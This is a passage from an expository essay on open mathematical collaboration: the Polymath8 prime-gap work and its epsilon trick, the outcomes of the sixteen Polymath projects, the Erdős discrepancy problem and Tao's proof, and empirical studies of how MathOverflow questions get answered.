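Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently, though without Maynard's exact numbers. *Small gaps between primes* acknowledges his proof of the theorem on larger clusters, with a slightly weaker bound. According to *Bounded gaps between primes*, a chapter of notes on number theory, he contributed his version to the group's later paper instead of publishing it separately. The project might therefore have found the new sieve itself, since Tao, its leader, was already close, and months of explaining the old sieve to others may have helped him. But his discovery is also evidence of how such ideas arise, because two people who knew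 the subject well reached this one separately and neither describes it as the product of a public thread.

Maynard's decision to keep his distance is also relevant to the early objection that the project would discourage others. Tao answered it by pointing to the many papers on prime gaps that individuals published in the following months, including Maynard's. Those papers show that the project did not stop traditional research, but it did make at least one very well-prepared person, Maynard, try to work on something else. If he had kept to that plan, the objectors would have been right about the most important case.

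### The second phase and the epsilon trick

Maynard and the group agreed to combine their efforts. He expected that his sieve could be merged with the estimates from the first phase. This worked for larger clusters, but the group found it hard to do for H₁ and turned instead to searching for better functions *F*. Making Maynard's code faster and running it on more powerful machines lowered the bound from 600 to 300. By February 2014 the bound was 252, according to the mathematician Ben Green's lecture notes, *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014).

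The group's harder target was a bound of 8, assuming the unproved Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which says that the primes are spread evenly for divisors almost as large as the numbers themselves. Under this assumption, *kJ*/*I* needs to exceed only 2. Maynard had achieved this for *k* = 5, where the tuple (0, 2, 6, 8, 12) gives a bound of 12. The group needed to achieve it for *k* = 4, where (0, 2, 6, 8) gives 8. It proved that Maynard's sieve could not do this without modification. Successive refinements raised the ratio to 1.845, 1.937 and then 1.951, but it stayed below 2 for weeks.

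The group got past the barrier with what Tao calls the "epsilon trick". It allows *F* to be non-zero where the variables add up to as much as 1 + ε, for some small ε, so there are more functions to choose from. In exchange, *J* counts only the region where the other *k* − 1 variables add up to at most 1 − ε. The gain outweighed the loss, and the ratio for *k* = 4 rose to 2.018. The argument needed a stronger version of the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture. Further refinements then allowed the participants to handle *k* = 3, where the tuple (0, 2, 6) gives a bound of 6. A known limitation of sieves, the parity obstruction, prevents these methods from giving a bound below 6.

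The trick also helped without any assumption. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) records that the group's best ratios before the trick were 3.986 for *k* = 53 and 4.002 for *k* = 54. With it, the group could use *k* = 50, and the narrowest 50-tuple has width 246. In early May 2014 the participants decided that further progress would take enormous amounts of computation, and stopped.

Tao credits the trick to a group that "stumbled upon" it after several weeks of effort. Like Maynard's idea, it was new and enlarged the set of weights that the sieve could use, but it was a smaller step. It adjusted a method that Maynard had already put into exact form, and the participants knew they had to get a particular number above 2.

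By the standard set out earlier, Polymath8 counts as solved, its first phase in 2013 and its second in 2014. But its goals had no natural end, so the participants had to decide when they had done enough.

### What the group added

The fall from 70,000,000 to 4,680, a factor of about 15,000, overstates the group's share of the achievement, because proving any finite bound was the hard part and Zhang's argument left so much room for improvement. Part of the group's contribution was to explain his work. Tao's posts set out methods that specialists used without comment, and readers corrected errors in the posts almost as soon as they appeared. Kowalski, citing the mathematician Régis de la Bretèche, thought that the project also unified many small improvements that would otherwise have appeared much more slowly, if at all. Kalai (2013), in *Polymath8*, judged that the polymath setting "looked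 advantageous for this project" compared with traditional ways of doing mathematics.

The group added optimisation, the epsilon trick and a detail of the original proof to Maynard's work. The 105-tuple in his paper came from the public database at MIT. Thomas Engelsma had computed it long before the project, but the project had put such tuples where anyone could find them.

The bound of 246 stood for twelve years. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, lowered it to 240 by combining Maynard's sieve with Zhang-type estimates, which the Polymath8 group had been unable to do. She used the epsilon trick and adapted estimates from the project's first phase, so that phase's work proved useful after all. She worked alone and without AI, as the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) noted days later, when AI companies announced bounds of 212 and 186. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026),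 a manuscript by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, lowered the bound further, to 182.

In a Chinese newspaper interview, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), Su Weijie, the OpenAI researcher behind the bound of 186, said that he did not regard it as a major breakthrough and that it still used the Maynard–Tao sieve. The race of 2026 therefore makes Polymath8's numerical optimisation look less impressive than it did in 2014, because one person or a machine can now do more of it. It detracts less from the group's explanations, which helped people understand why the bounds held.

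### What it cost the participants

Everyone's mistakes remained visible on the blogs. Gergely Harcos posted several supposed proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false, and Michel described feeling dizzy at the thought that any mathematician in the world could see an error of his forever. Acquaintances told Pace Nielsen they were impressed by his bravery in taking part. Most of those who wrote about this exposure said they got used to it, and Maynard thought he was lucky not to have realised how many people were reading, because he might have posted less. These accounts don't show how many people stayed silent, but Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate who followed the project with classmates, suspected that many students elsewhere were following it too.

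Credit was a more serious problem for people without secure jobs. Contributions ranged from a single comment to months of programming, and nobody had the authority to decide who was a full author. Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have tenure, took part knowing that his work might count for nothing in his tenure review. Maynard, who had no permanent post, had the same worry. He accepted the risk because the second phase was so closely associated with a paper he had already written under his own name, and he kept other projects going. A junior researcher with a comparable idea and no such paper would have good reason to keep the idea out of a public thread until the work was finished.

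Dividing the work also meant that some coauthors did not understand the whole paper. The draft of the first phase's results ran to 163 pages, about three times the length of Zhang's paper. Nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the research, which Tao considered a strength of the format. Castryck found it "somewhat uncomfortable" to be a coauthor without having grasped every detail. Kowalski checked the draft line by line and found only one minor mathematical mistake, though the referees later found a few more slips. He attributed the low number of problems partly to Tao's guidance, and warned that a similarly long paper by a loosely organised group might have serious errors if its authors wrote their sections independently and did not fully master every part of the argument.

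## Polymath projects that stalled or were finished by one person

People usually cite Polymath1 and Polymath8, but most of the other projects went less well. The Polymath wiki lists sixteen numbered projects, launched or proposed between 2009 and 2018. The table gives the outcome of each by the standard set out earlier. It records what the participants achieved, not whether the problem is still open.

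| No. | Goal | Launched | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem | Feb 2009 | Solved, 2009 |
| 2 | Decide whether every "explicitly defined" Banach space contains one of the classical sequence spaces | Feb 2009 | Stalled, despite a relaunch in 2010 |
| 3 | The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on paths between corners of many-dimensional solids | Sept 2010 | Stalled |
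| 4 | A fast way to find large primes without using chance | Aug 2009 | Partly solved; paper published |
| 5 | The Erdős discrepancy problem | Jan 2010 | Stalled, 2012; Tao's proof of 2015 used its results |
| 6 | Better bounds for Roth's theorem | Proposed Feb 2011 | No recorded launch |
| 7 | The hot spots conjecture for acute triangles | June 2012 | Stalled; others proved it in 2020 |
| 8 | Smaller gaps between primes | June 2013 | Solved, 2013 and 2014 |
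| 9 | Limits on computation from a theorem about infinite games | Nov 2013 | Stalled |
| 10 | Better bounds for the sunflower lemma | Nov 2015 | Stalled |
| 11 | Frankl's union-closed conjecture | Jan 2016 | Stalled, 2017 |
| 12 | Rota's basis conjecture | Proposed Feb 2017 | Stalled |
| 13 | How often random dice beat one another in a circle | Proposed Apr 2017 | Partly solved; paper in 2022 |
| 14 | Classify homogeneous norms on groups | Dec 2017 | Solved in five days |
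| 15 | A lower upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant | Jan 2018 | Solved: from 0.5 to 0.22 |
| 16 | A simpler proof that colouring the plane takes at least five colours | Apr 2018 | Partly solved: much smaller examples |

Four of the sixteen projects reached their goal, and four more produced part of an answer, if Polymath5 counts. Seven stalled and one hardly began. The four successes started from favourable positions. Polymath1 worked on a theorem already known to be true, Polymath8 and Polymath15 could lower a number a little at a time, and the people who happened to be reading Polymath14 turned out to be able to answer its question. Most of the stalled projects set out to prove a famous conjecture that nobody knew how to attack. Polymath10 also had a number to improve, but decades of work had barely improved it, and the project did not reach its goal.

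### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In late 2009 Gowers described several possible projects on his blog and asked readers to choose. The post on a problem of Paul Erdős's drew nearly 150 comments, and on 6 January 2010 Gowers wrote an "emergency" post to say that it was clearly the favourite (Quanta Magazine, *A Magical Answer to an 80-Year-Old Puzzle*, 2015). Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, had posed the problem around 1932.

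Erdős conjectured that every infinite sequence *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, … of +1s and −1s has infinite discrepancy. The discrepancy is the largest value, ignoring sign, that the sum *x*<sub>*d*</sub> + *x*<sub>2*d*</sub> + … + *x*<sub>*nd*</sub> reaches for any step *d* and number of terms *n*. In the alternating sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, …, for example, the sums with *d* = 1 never exceed 1, but *d* = 2 picks out only the −1s, so those sums grow in size without limit.

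The smallest case is short enough to do by hand. Suppose a sequence has discrepancy 1. A sum of an even number of +1s and −1s is even, so for every step the sum must be 0 after two terms, after four, and so on. The terms therefore cancel in pairs: *x*₁ with *x*₂, *x*₃ with *x*₄, and in general *x*<sub>*d*</sub> with *x*<sub>2*d*</sub> and *x*<sub>3*d*</sub> with *x*<sub>4*d*</sub>. Let *x*₁ be +1 (if it is −1, reverse every sign). Then:

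- *x*₂ = −1, *x*₄ = +1 and *x*₈ = −1, because each cancels the one before it in this list;
- *x*₃ = −1, because it cancels *x*₄, and *x*₆ = +1, because it cancels *x*₃;
- *x*₅ = −1, because it cancels *x*₆, and *x*₁₀ = +1, because it cancels *x*₅;
- *x*₇ = +1 and *x*₉ = −1, because they cancel *x*₈ and *x*₁₀.

The term *x*₁₁ can have either sign. Choosing +1 gives + − − + − + + − − + +, the example in Gowers's *Erdős and Arithmetic Progressions* (2015), and checking each step *d* confirms that its discrepancy is 1. Adding a twelfth term would raise the discrepancy, because *x*₁₂ would have to be +1 to cancel *x*₉ when *d* = 3 and −1 to cancel *x*₆ when *d* = 6.

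Allowing discrepancy 2 makes the problem far bigger. The Polymath5 participants wrote a program that found sequences of 1,124 terms, and Gowers reported that this appeared to be the maximum. Two computer scientists, Konev and Lisitsa (2014), later corrected that figure in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*. They translated the question into a long logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. They found a sequence of 1,160 terms and produced a proof, about 13 gigabytes long, that 1,161 is impossible. Polymath5 participants had written on the project's wiki that a clever computer search was unlikely to settle the matter, but they had also published their figure where others could try to beat it.

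The length of these sequences helps explain why a general proof is so hard. Gowers pointed out that an argument that the discrepancy eventually exceeds every limit must not also prove that every 1,000-term sequence has discrepancy at least 3, because that is false.

### What the group found, and where it stopped

The long sequences the computer produced had a partly multiplicative structure. A sequence is completely multiplicative if *x*<sub>*mn*</sub> = *x*<sub>*m*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub> for all *m* and *n*. In that case the terms at *d*, 2*d*, 3*d*, … are the original sequence multiplied by *x*<sub>*d*</sub>, so for every step *d* their sums have the same size as the ordinary sums *x*₁ + … + *x*<sub>*n*</sub>.

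One such sequence comes close to refuting the conjecture. To find its *n*th term, divide *n* by 3 until the result is no longer divisible by 3. The term is +1 if that result leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and −1 if it leaves remainder 2. The sum of the first *n* terms then equals the number of 1s in *n* written in base 3. For example, 13 is 111 in base 3, so the first 13 terms sum to 3. In the first million terms the sum never exceeds 13, whereas random signs would typically give sums of around 1,000. The sums do grow without limit, but too slowly for any crude estimate to show it.

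Tao, a participant, turned the multiplicative pattern into a theorem with a few lines of Fourier analysis, a technique for breaking functions into waves. He showed that if some sequence of +1s and −1s had bounded discrepancy, there would also be a completely multiplicative sequence of complex numbers of absolute value 1 for which the average squared size of the sums was bounded. Ruling out such a multiplicative sequence would therefore prove Erdős's conjecture.

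Before the problem was solved, Gowers wrote that a pessimist could take the reduction to show that the multiplicative problem was just as hard as the original. He thought the extra structure made such pessimism premature, but no one in the group could settle the point. Even with an exact problem and a correct theorem about it, they had no accepted way to tell whether they were closer to a solution.

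Other approaches also ran into difficulties. The sequence 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, … has discrepancy 1 although two thirds of its terms are nonzero, so a proof cannot rely only on the terms being large on average. Moses Charikar, another participant, got round this by showing that it was enough to find suitable weights, concentrated on numbers with many divisors, for which a certain expression in the squares of the sums could never be negative. Participants searched for the weights by computer and tried to guess a general rule from the output. But the data were hard to interpret, and because sequences of low discrepancy can be so long, any calculation big enough to be informative was very slow. Kalai proposed a version of the conjecture in modular arithmetic, hoping that algebraic methods would work on it, but they had not worked.

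Kalai (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem has been solved by Terence Tao*, records that the Polymath project on the problem ran in 2010 and had a few more posts in 2012. The project stalled despite substantial effort. Gargiulo and colleagues counted 2,586 posts by 107 users, about 700 more posts than in the successful Polymath1. The project seems to have needed mathematics that did not yet exist, namely a way to control how the nearby terms of a multiplicative sequence are related.

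### How Tao finished it

In January 2015 Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł found a way to study those relations, which mathematicians had long considered out of reach. Tao began working with them on applications to other problems. On 6 September he published a blog post about their work on one of these problems, which he said reminded him of a Sudoku puzzle.

A few days later Uwe Stroinski, who had taken part in Polymath5, commented that the Erdős discrepancy problem seemed similar and asked whether the new methods might apply. He was a mathematics instructor in Reutlingen, Germany, with a doctorate from Tübingen, according to Scientific American's *Math Whiz Solves a Master's Riddle*. Tao replied that he didn't think so, because the methods looked useful for constructing sequences that keep their discrepancy low for a while, and he wanted to show that every sequence eventually fails. He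 later realised he could prove the conjecture if he could control one complicated sum, and the idea for doing so came to him while he waited for his son to finish a piano lesson. He submitted the paper on 17 September, less than two weeks after the comment. *Frogs and Lily Pads and Discrepancy* (2015), a post on another blog, also traces the proof to the discussion under Tao's posts that month.

In *The Erdős discrepancy problem* (2015), Tao lists three ingredients of his proof and credits two of them to Polymath5. The proof begins with the reduction to multiplicative sequences, in a slightly different form that allows the sequence to be random. Tao reproduces this argument from the project's website.

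The new ingredient starts from the assumption that the sums stay bounded. Any block of consecutive terms then also has a bounded sum, because it is the difference between two sums that start at the first term. If nearby terms were unrelated, a block of *H* terms would typically add up to about √*H*, which exceeds any fixed bound once *H* is large enough. So nearby terms must be related. A theorem Tao had just proved in *The logarithmically averaged Chowla and Elliott conjectures for two-point correlations* (2015) implies that a multiplicative sequence can have such relations only if it closely resembles one of a few simple patterns. These are built from repeating sequences like 1, −1, 0, sometimes with a slow rotation added.

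The central trick in Tao's work, as Quanta Magazine describes it, is to go through a candidate sequence in chunks. At each chunk, either the discrepancy becomes too large or the entropy of the sequence, a measure of its randomness, drops by a definite amount. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the drops have to stop. The density increment in Polymath1 works in much the same way, using a density that cannot rise above 1.

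That left the sequences that imitate a simple pattern. An extension of another Polymath5 argument, a more elaborate version of the base-3 calculation, shows that these sequences also have sums that grow without limit. The proof also implies that weights of the kind Charikar wanted exist, but it gives no way to write them down.

By the earlier standard, Polymath5 had stalled in 2012 and became a partial success in 2015, when Tao needed its results. Tao recalled that the problem had been like a smooth wrecking ball before the project and "had handles" afterwards, an image he attributed to Gowers. The paper supports his recollection, since the first and last steps of the proof come from the project, although people tend to find earlier work more useful in hindsight.

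It is less clear how much of this depended on having many people. Tao found the reduction himself in 2010 and also supplied the new theorem, so a closed group that included him might have got as far. Openness mattered more clearly in that the project left its unfinished work on a public website and made Stroinski, who had no part in Tao's research with Matomäki and Radziwiłł, familiar enough with the problem to recognise it in a post about something else. In a comment, he suggested a connection that even Tao at first judged superficial.

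Several other public projects had a similar sequel, in which an individual or a small group brought a new method. In July 2010 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson launched a project that the Polymath wiki lists as polymath-like. It concerned two measures of how easily a change in the inputs of a yes-or-no function changes its output, and whether one could be vastly larger than the other. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that it cannot, in an argument of about two pages. Huang started from a reformulation that Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial had published in 1992, so in this case the starting point came from the ordinary research literature. Also in 2019, four researchers greatly improved the sunflower bound. In 2022 Justin Gilmer made the largest advance in decades on the conjecture of Polymath11, which is that if a finite collection of sets contains the union of any two of its members, some element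 belongs to at least half of the sets. Gilmer proved this with 1 percent in place of half, whereas earlier guarantees had shrunk towards zero as the collection grew.

### Finding primes and hot spots

Finding a large prime is easy if one may pick numbers at random and test them. Polymath4 looked for a fast method that doesn't use randomness. The best proven method of this kind takes roughly √*N* steps to find a prime above *N*, and the participants hoped to do clearly better. They managed it for the related task of determining whether the number of primes in a given interval is odd or even. An interval with an odd number of primes must contain at least one, and one can find a prime by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half with an odd number, until a single prime is left. But an even number may be zero, so the search has to start from an interval with an odd number of primes,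 and the group had no guaranteed way to find one. It published the partial result.

Polymath7 began in June 2012 to work on the hot spots conjecture for triangles. The conjecture is that if someone heats an insulated triangular plate unevenly and waits, the hottest point will end up on the edge, except for special starting temperatures. In the long run, the temperature follows whichever uneven pattern fades most slowly, so the task is to show that this pattern has its maximum on the edge. Mathematicians already knew this was true for right-angled and obtuse triangles.

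The group's main plan for acute triangles was to compute the pattern for a finite number of shapes and show that each result also held for all triangles close enough to that shape. This required guaranteed limits on the error in every calculation. The plan was difficult to carry out near the equilateral triangle, where two patterns fade equally slowly, so a small change of shape can drastically alter the slowest one. Very thin triangles needed a separate argument. Participation faded before anyone had combined the parts into a complete proof.

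Bartłomiej Siudeja, who had joined the discussion, later proved the conjecture for acute triangles with an angle of at most 30 degrees. Chris Judge and Sugata Mondal published a proof for all triangles in 2020. They gradually deformed a triangle into a right-angled one and tracked the points where the temperature's slope is zero. The group had planned instead to cover all shapes by computer. The project's part in the final proof is much harder to see than it was for Polymath5.

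### The same format on easier problems

Tao also organised four mini-polymaths between 2009 and 2012, in which anyone could help solve a problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) points out that participants knew a solution existed and needed no advanced mathematics. All four groups succeeded, and the first found five proofs. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (Corneli, Martin and colleagues, 2018) notes that some groups took more than 24 hours to solve their one problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three. Many contestants fail to solve all three, which suggests that an open group was more reliable than a typical contestant but sometimes much slower.

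The mini-polymaths can be compared with the research projects because both used the same format and drew dozens of participants. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) found that a smaller share of participants wrote most of the comments in the research projects. Comments came more slowly there overall, but the fastest exchanges were faster than any in the mini-polymaths. The research comments were also more polite and stayed closer to the wording of the original post. A program could tell the two kinds of comment apart with about 90 percent accuracy, even from words unrelated to the topic.

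The difference in concentration fits Gowers's view that even small contributions to research require understanding the whole. It may also have a simpler cause, since a discussion that lasts for months will lose most of its casual visitors, however hard the problem is.

Kloumann and colleagues then tested whether a program could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. This was harder than telling research problems from olympiad problems, but the program did clearly better than the baseline methods and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. The text of a comment was a better guide than the reactions to it. Important comments therefore do differ from others to some extent, but neither the program nor mathematically trained outsiders could identify them dependably. The highlights also record only what participants considered important, which can be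 far from a comment's eventual value. For example, the reader best placed to judge Stroinski's question first answered it with a no.

### What can be learned from counting posts

Gargiulo and colleagues examined five projects: Polymath1, 4, 5, 8 and 15. In all of them except Polymath4, a tenth of the users wrote about 80 percent of the posts. In Polymath4, a fifth of the users wrote that share. Polymath4 also had the fewest posts, with 545 from 63 users.

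Gargiulo and colleagues also compared the number of people active each day with the number of posts, after smoothing both over a week. Posts grew as the number of users to the power 1.46, so twice as many users corresponded to about 2.75 times as many posts. The most active members wrote more on days when many occasional contributors were present, and Gargiulo and colleagues conclude that the occasional contributors made the others more productive. But a promising idea would attract visitors and prompt the regulars to write more at the same time, which would produce the same pattern without either group influencing the other. The number of posts is also a poor measure of progress. Polymath5 stalled, yet its exponent of 1.46 was between those of Polymath1 (1.30) and Polymath8 (1.65), which both succeeded.

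To measure novelty, the study recorded which of 25,035 mathematical terms occurred in each post. A post scored highly if it shared few terms with earlier posts, especially recent ones, and many with later ones. In Polymath1, 4 and 8, the most active users wrote more than their share of the high-scoring posts. In Polymath15 the next most active group did, and in Polymath5 the occasional contributors did.

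This is the most interesting evidence in the study for an open invitation, but shared vocabulary is only loosely connected with mathematical importance. Someone who introduces a false lead that occupies everybody for a week will score higher than someone who repairs a proof using the existing terms. The Polymath5 result does suggest that occasional contributors often changed the subject of the discussion, but only a reader who follows the mathematics can judge whether the change was for the better.

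The choice of projects limits the findings further. The study covered only projects that had led to a peer-reviewed publication. It included Polymath5, although the paper that solved that project's problem has a single author. It left out Polymath2, 3, 7 and 9 to 12, so its figures cannot show whether failed projects had fewer occasional contributors, less novelty or a different division of labour. The data for Polymath5 end on 2 September 2012, three years before Stroinski left his comment on Tao's blog.

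## MathOverflow: small questions and how they get answered

Most of the stalled polymath projects had taken on famous conjectures. MathOverflow, which opened about six months after Polymath1 announced its proof, deals with much smaller problems. Mathematicians use it to ask each other about single steps in their research, such as whether an object with certain properties exists. Strangers answer most of these questions, often within a few hours.

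### What the site accepts

Anton Geraschenko, then a graduate student at Berkeley, started MathOverflow with other students and postdocs there. They copied the format of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Geraschenko expected it to suit mathematicians because they like reducing problems to small versions and playing with other people's.

According to the Simons Foundation's *The Global Math Commons* (2011), a MathOverflow question has to be specific, answerable and at research level, but not so hard that answering it would amount to a research programme. The site's help page gives a typical example: "Can this hypothesis in that theorem be relaxed in this way?" The site advises people with vaguer questions to work out what concrete goal they are moving towards, and not to ask if they can't think of one. If they have a goal but their question is very broad, it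 advises them to break it into more focused ones.

At first many users wanted to discuss anything that interested mathematicians. The moderators told them that discussions belonged on blogs, and the users reasonably replied that they didn't have blogs. The moderators kept discussions off the site and moved arguments about the site itself to a separate forum. Scott Morrison, a moderator who later started the first thread of Polymath8, thought this strictness had attracted distinguished mathematicians who regarded social media as a waste of time.

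Users also enforce the rules themselves. In 2011 they earned 10 points for each upvote on a question or answer they had posted, and 15 when an asker accepted their answer. Anyone with 3,000 points could vote to close a question, and anyone with 10,000 could delete a closed one. So the people who decided what belonged on the site were mostly those who had done well at asking and answering the kind of question it already accepted.

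### A hundred questions about groups

*What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?* (Martin and Pease, 2013) examined 100 questions about group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. In 36, the asker wanted to know whether, or under what conditions, a statement was true. In another 28, the asker described an object or phenomenon and asked what was known about it. Another 14 were requests for an example, and most of the rest were requests for formulas, alternative proofs, references or explanations.

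Of the 100 questions, 78 received a reasonable answer and another 12 received a partial or otherwise helpful one. People offered relevant facts or short chains of reasoning and expected readers to fill in the rest, so the answers rarely looked like published proofs. They cited the literature in 56 percent of the responses and gave explicit examples in 34 percent. They often began with a phrase like "I may be wrong but...", and in 37 percent of the discussions somebody acknowledged an error. That figure doesn't include errors that nobody noticed.

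*Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* reproduces an exchange from April 2011 about long chains of groups, each contained in the next. Derek Holt described a way to build such chains that required a certain prime number to be odd. Another user, Jack Schmidt, asked why it had to be odd, and two hours later Holt agreed that it didn't. The user who had posted the original question thanked them and said he would take Holt's word for it until he had convinced himself.

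Martin and Pease attribute the site's effectiveness to information sharing. Typically, someone already knew the missing fact or could easily derive it from a paper the asker had not read. They found little serious disagreement and little work on new concepts or definitions, whereas about a tenth of the comments in one mini-polymath concerned concepts. They sampled only one well-established field, but a preliminary look at other technical areas of the site gave the same impression.

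### Five kinds of contribution

Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut studied how answers develop in *Collaborative Problem Solving* (2014). They drew 150 questions at random from those posted by September 2011 and had at least three people rate each of the 737 comments, answers and edits. The raters knew mathematics at undergraduate level, so they could usually recognise a comment's purpose but were less able to judge whether it was right. The study sorted the contributions into five kinds.

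| Kind of contribution | What the contributor does | Share of questions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Providing information | Gives a definition, a fact or a whole solution | 91.3% |
| Clarifying the question | Changes the question or asks what it means | 38.0% |
| Critiquing an answer | Points out an error or suggests an improvement | 45.3% |
| Revising an answer | Corrects or improves an existing answer | 42.7% |
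| Extending an answer | Gives a new answer that uses earlier ideas | 22.0% |

The typical question had four contributors and about 300 views, and only five of the 150 received no answer. The researchers also interviewed 16 of the site's most active users, nine of them professors, to learn how the contributions fitted together. All were men, and each had made at least 350 contributions, so the site worked well for them.

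One interviewee said that he usually answered questions by himself. Another had answered a question partly to learn the material. He said his first version was like a B-minus paper, and that he rewrote it into an A-minus one after other users commented on it. A third said that he and another user had used the same idea in their answers, and that someone else then took it further and found a more striking example.

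MathOverflow users also help askers clarify their questions. A professor said in an interview that askers often "are not even really sure of what question they want to ask". He recalled a question whose literal answer was much less interesting than the answer to a nearby question. He and others steered the asker towards the second question, which they thought was the one he had in mind. Conceptual problems need this sort of help, and here experts gave it to a stranger for free.

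Extending an answer comes closest to what Gowers hoped for from shared discussion, but it was the rarest of the five. Revision and critique were about twice as common. So the site works mostly like a broadcast search, except that other people check and edit the answers.

### Votes and credit

To estimate how much each kind of contribution helped, Tausczik and colleagues tracked the vote-based score of each question's best answer over the question's first two days. Within each question, they compared hours with different contributions, adjusting for the previous hour's score and the time since posting. They weighted each contribution from 0 to 1 by how substantial it was.

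New information of full weight raised the best score by 0.35 points in the hour it appeared, an extension by 0.43 and a revision by 0.51. These effects are fairly large, since the average rise was 0.06 points an hour. Improving someone else's answer apparently helped at least as much as adding new information, which is the study's best evidence that the site is more than a broadcast search.

Clarifying the question, by contrast, lowered the best score by 0.08 in the same hour and by another 0.08 in the next, then raised it by 0.16 in the hour after that. The study concludes that all five kinds of contribution improved solutions, but the measured effects of clarification add up to about zero. (The sum is approximate because the model also adjusts for the previous score.) Critique did slightly better, with a total of −0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.08, though only the last of those three figures was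 statistically significant.

The early loss may occur because an answer that suited the vague version of a question no longer fits the precise one. The regression may also understate the value of clarification. If a clarification enables somebody to write a good answer two hours later, that answer is counted under providing information. A total of zero is therefore weak evidence that clarifying doesn't help.

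The study also has broader limits. Votes show what readers liked, and some readers may not have checked the mathematics. The contributions together explained only 3.3 percent of the variation in how scores changed. The sample excluded career questions, requests for references or other known information, and questions that users had criticised as too easy, including closed ones. The remaining questions were research-level and about specific problems, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a question is too vague for the site.

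Credit goes mainly to people who ask or answer questions. People who clarify or criticise get much less, and earned no reputation points for doing so. Tausczik (2016), in *Citation and Attribution in Open Science*, found 93 articles published up to January 2015 that cited MathOverflow, with 109 citations in total. Of these, 81 percent were to a single contribution, usually an answer and otherwise a question. None was to a comment on its own, although people often clarify questions in comments. In 58 percent of the citations, one of the article's authors had asked the question, so a typical use was to get one missing piece from one other person.

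### "Is the theory of categories decidable?"

The exchange that Tausczik and colleagues describe in most detail is also the closest to conceptual work. It concerns categories, which consist of objects and arrows between them, such as sets and the functions between them, with a rule for following one arrow by another. Some standard theorems about categories concern diagrams of arrows. For example, if certain arrows in a diagram can be undone, then so can another. In January 2010 a user called A. Rex suggested that a computer might prove such theorems more easily than a person.

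A theory is decidable if a computer could follow a fixed procedure to determine, for any statement in the theory's language, whether it is true. A. Rex asked whether the theory of categories is decidable. He was specifically interested in abelian categories, a kind in which those theorems about diagrams hold.

The question was ambiguous, because he had not said which statements the procedure should handle. One professor commented that it was not obvious how to formalize the question. Joel David Hamkins, another professor, saw several reasonable interpretations, "totally different in nature", and answered two of them. A third professor, François Dorais, replied that the question had made perfect sense to him, and gave a precise logical version. He later pointed to a page of a standard textbook for the axioms.

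A. Rex then rewrote his question. Hamkins agreed that Dorais's version was the best way to think about the problem, and connected it to part of his own earlier answer. Dorais objected that it wasn't that easy. For a few hours it was unclear whether Hamkins's original answer was sufficient, and then both men posted essentially the same solution at about the same time.

*Is the theory of categories decidable?* (2010) reproduces Hamkins's revised answer, which first specifies the language. Statements in this language can refer to all objects or all arrows, combine arrows, and specify where an arrow starts and ends. The question is whether a procedure can determine, for any given statement, whether it holds in all categories, and the answer is no.

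A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Any group can be treated as a category with one object and an arrow for each operation. Let *G* be the statement that there is only one object and every arrow can be undone. For any statement *S* about groups, "if *G*, then *S*" is true in all categories exactly when *S* is true in all groups. A procedure for deciding which statements are true in all categories would therefore also decide which are true in all groups. Logicians had already proved that no procedure can do this for groups, so none can do it for categories.

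Hamkins also sketched why groups are undecidable. All the ways of rearranging the integers form a group, in which shifting every integer by *n* places can represent the number *n*. Doing one shift after another adds their numbers, and a slightly longer condition expresses that one number divides another. Alfred Tarski had found that this group contains enough arithmetic to rule out a decision procedure for groups in general.

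This settled the general question but not the one about abelian categories. Every abelian category has zero arrows, which usually cannot be undone, so the same method does not turn a group into an abelian category. A day later Bjorn Poonen, who had more expertise in the relevant area, answered the specific question. He wrote that his answer built on those of Dorais and Hamkins. By the end, nine people had contributed, three of them substantially.

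By the standard used for the polymath projects, the problem was solved in January 2010, although nobody had stated it exactly at the start. The participants had two advantages that most conceptual problems don't offer. Logicians had agreed on what "decidable" means since the 1930s, so the participants only had to choose among existing definitions. They could also ask A. Rex which version he meant. People still dispute what it means for an AI system to know something, and no single person can say which definition is right.

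The exchange was also unusual for MathOverflow because the question needed a great deal of clarification and still led to an important extension. Among the 150 questions, those that needed more clarification tended to receive fewer extensions, after adjusting for how much information people provided.

### Problems the site turns away

The 90 percent success rate applies to questions that people chose to suit the site, and Martin and Pease suggest that it is so high because askers have become good at choosing such questions. Suppose a field has 100 open questions, of which 30 are precise and small enough to post. If users answer 27 of those, the site's success rate is 90 percent, but 73 of the field's questions are still open.

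The rules also leave much of the difficulty of a conceptual problem to the asker. The advice to break a broad question into focused ones helps only those who can see how to do it. An alignment researcher who had settled on a definition of knowledge could post a precise question about its consequences and have a good chance of an answer, but one who wanted help choosing the definition would probably have to go elsewhere.

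Other question-and-answer sites accept more open-ended questions. *Which Size Matters?* (Tausczik, Wang and Choi, 2017) studied questions about large-scale data on three sites for programming, statistics and data science. The questions it calls conceptual rarely received a good solution when few people viewed them, but often received one when many did. But these askers generally wanted an explanation of existing concepts. One asked whether a standard statistical method could cope with data whose behaviour changes over time. The evidence for the pattern is also weak, because the benefit of a larger audience did not differ significantly between conceptual questions and requests to fix an error.

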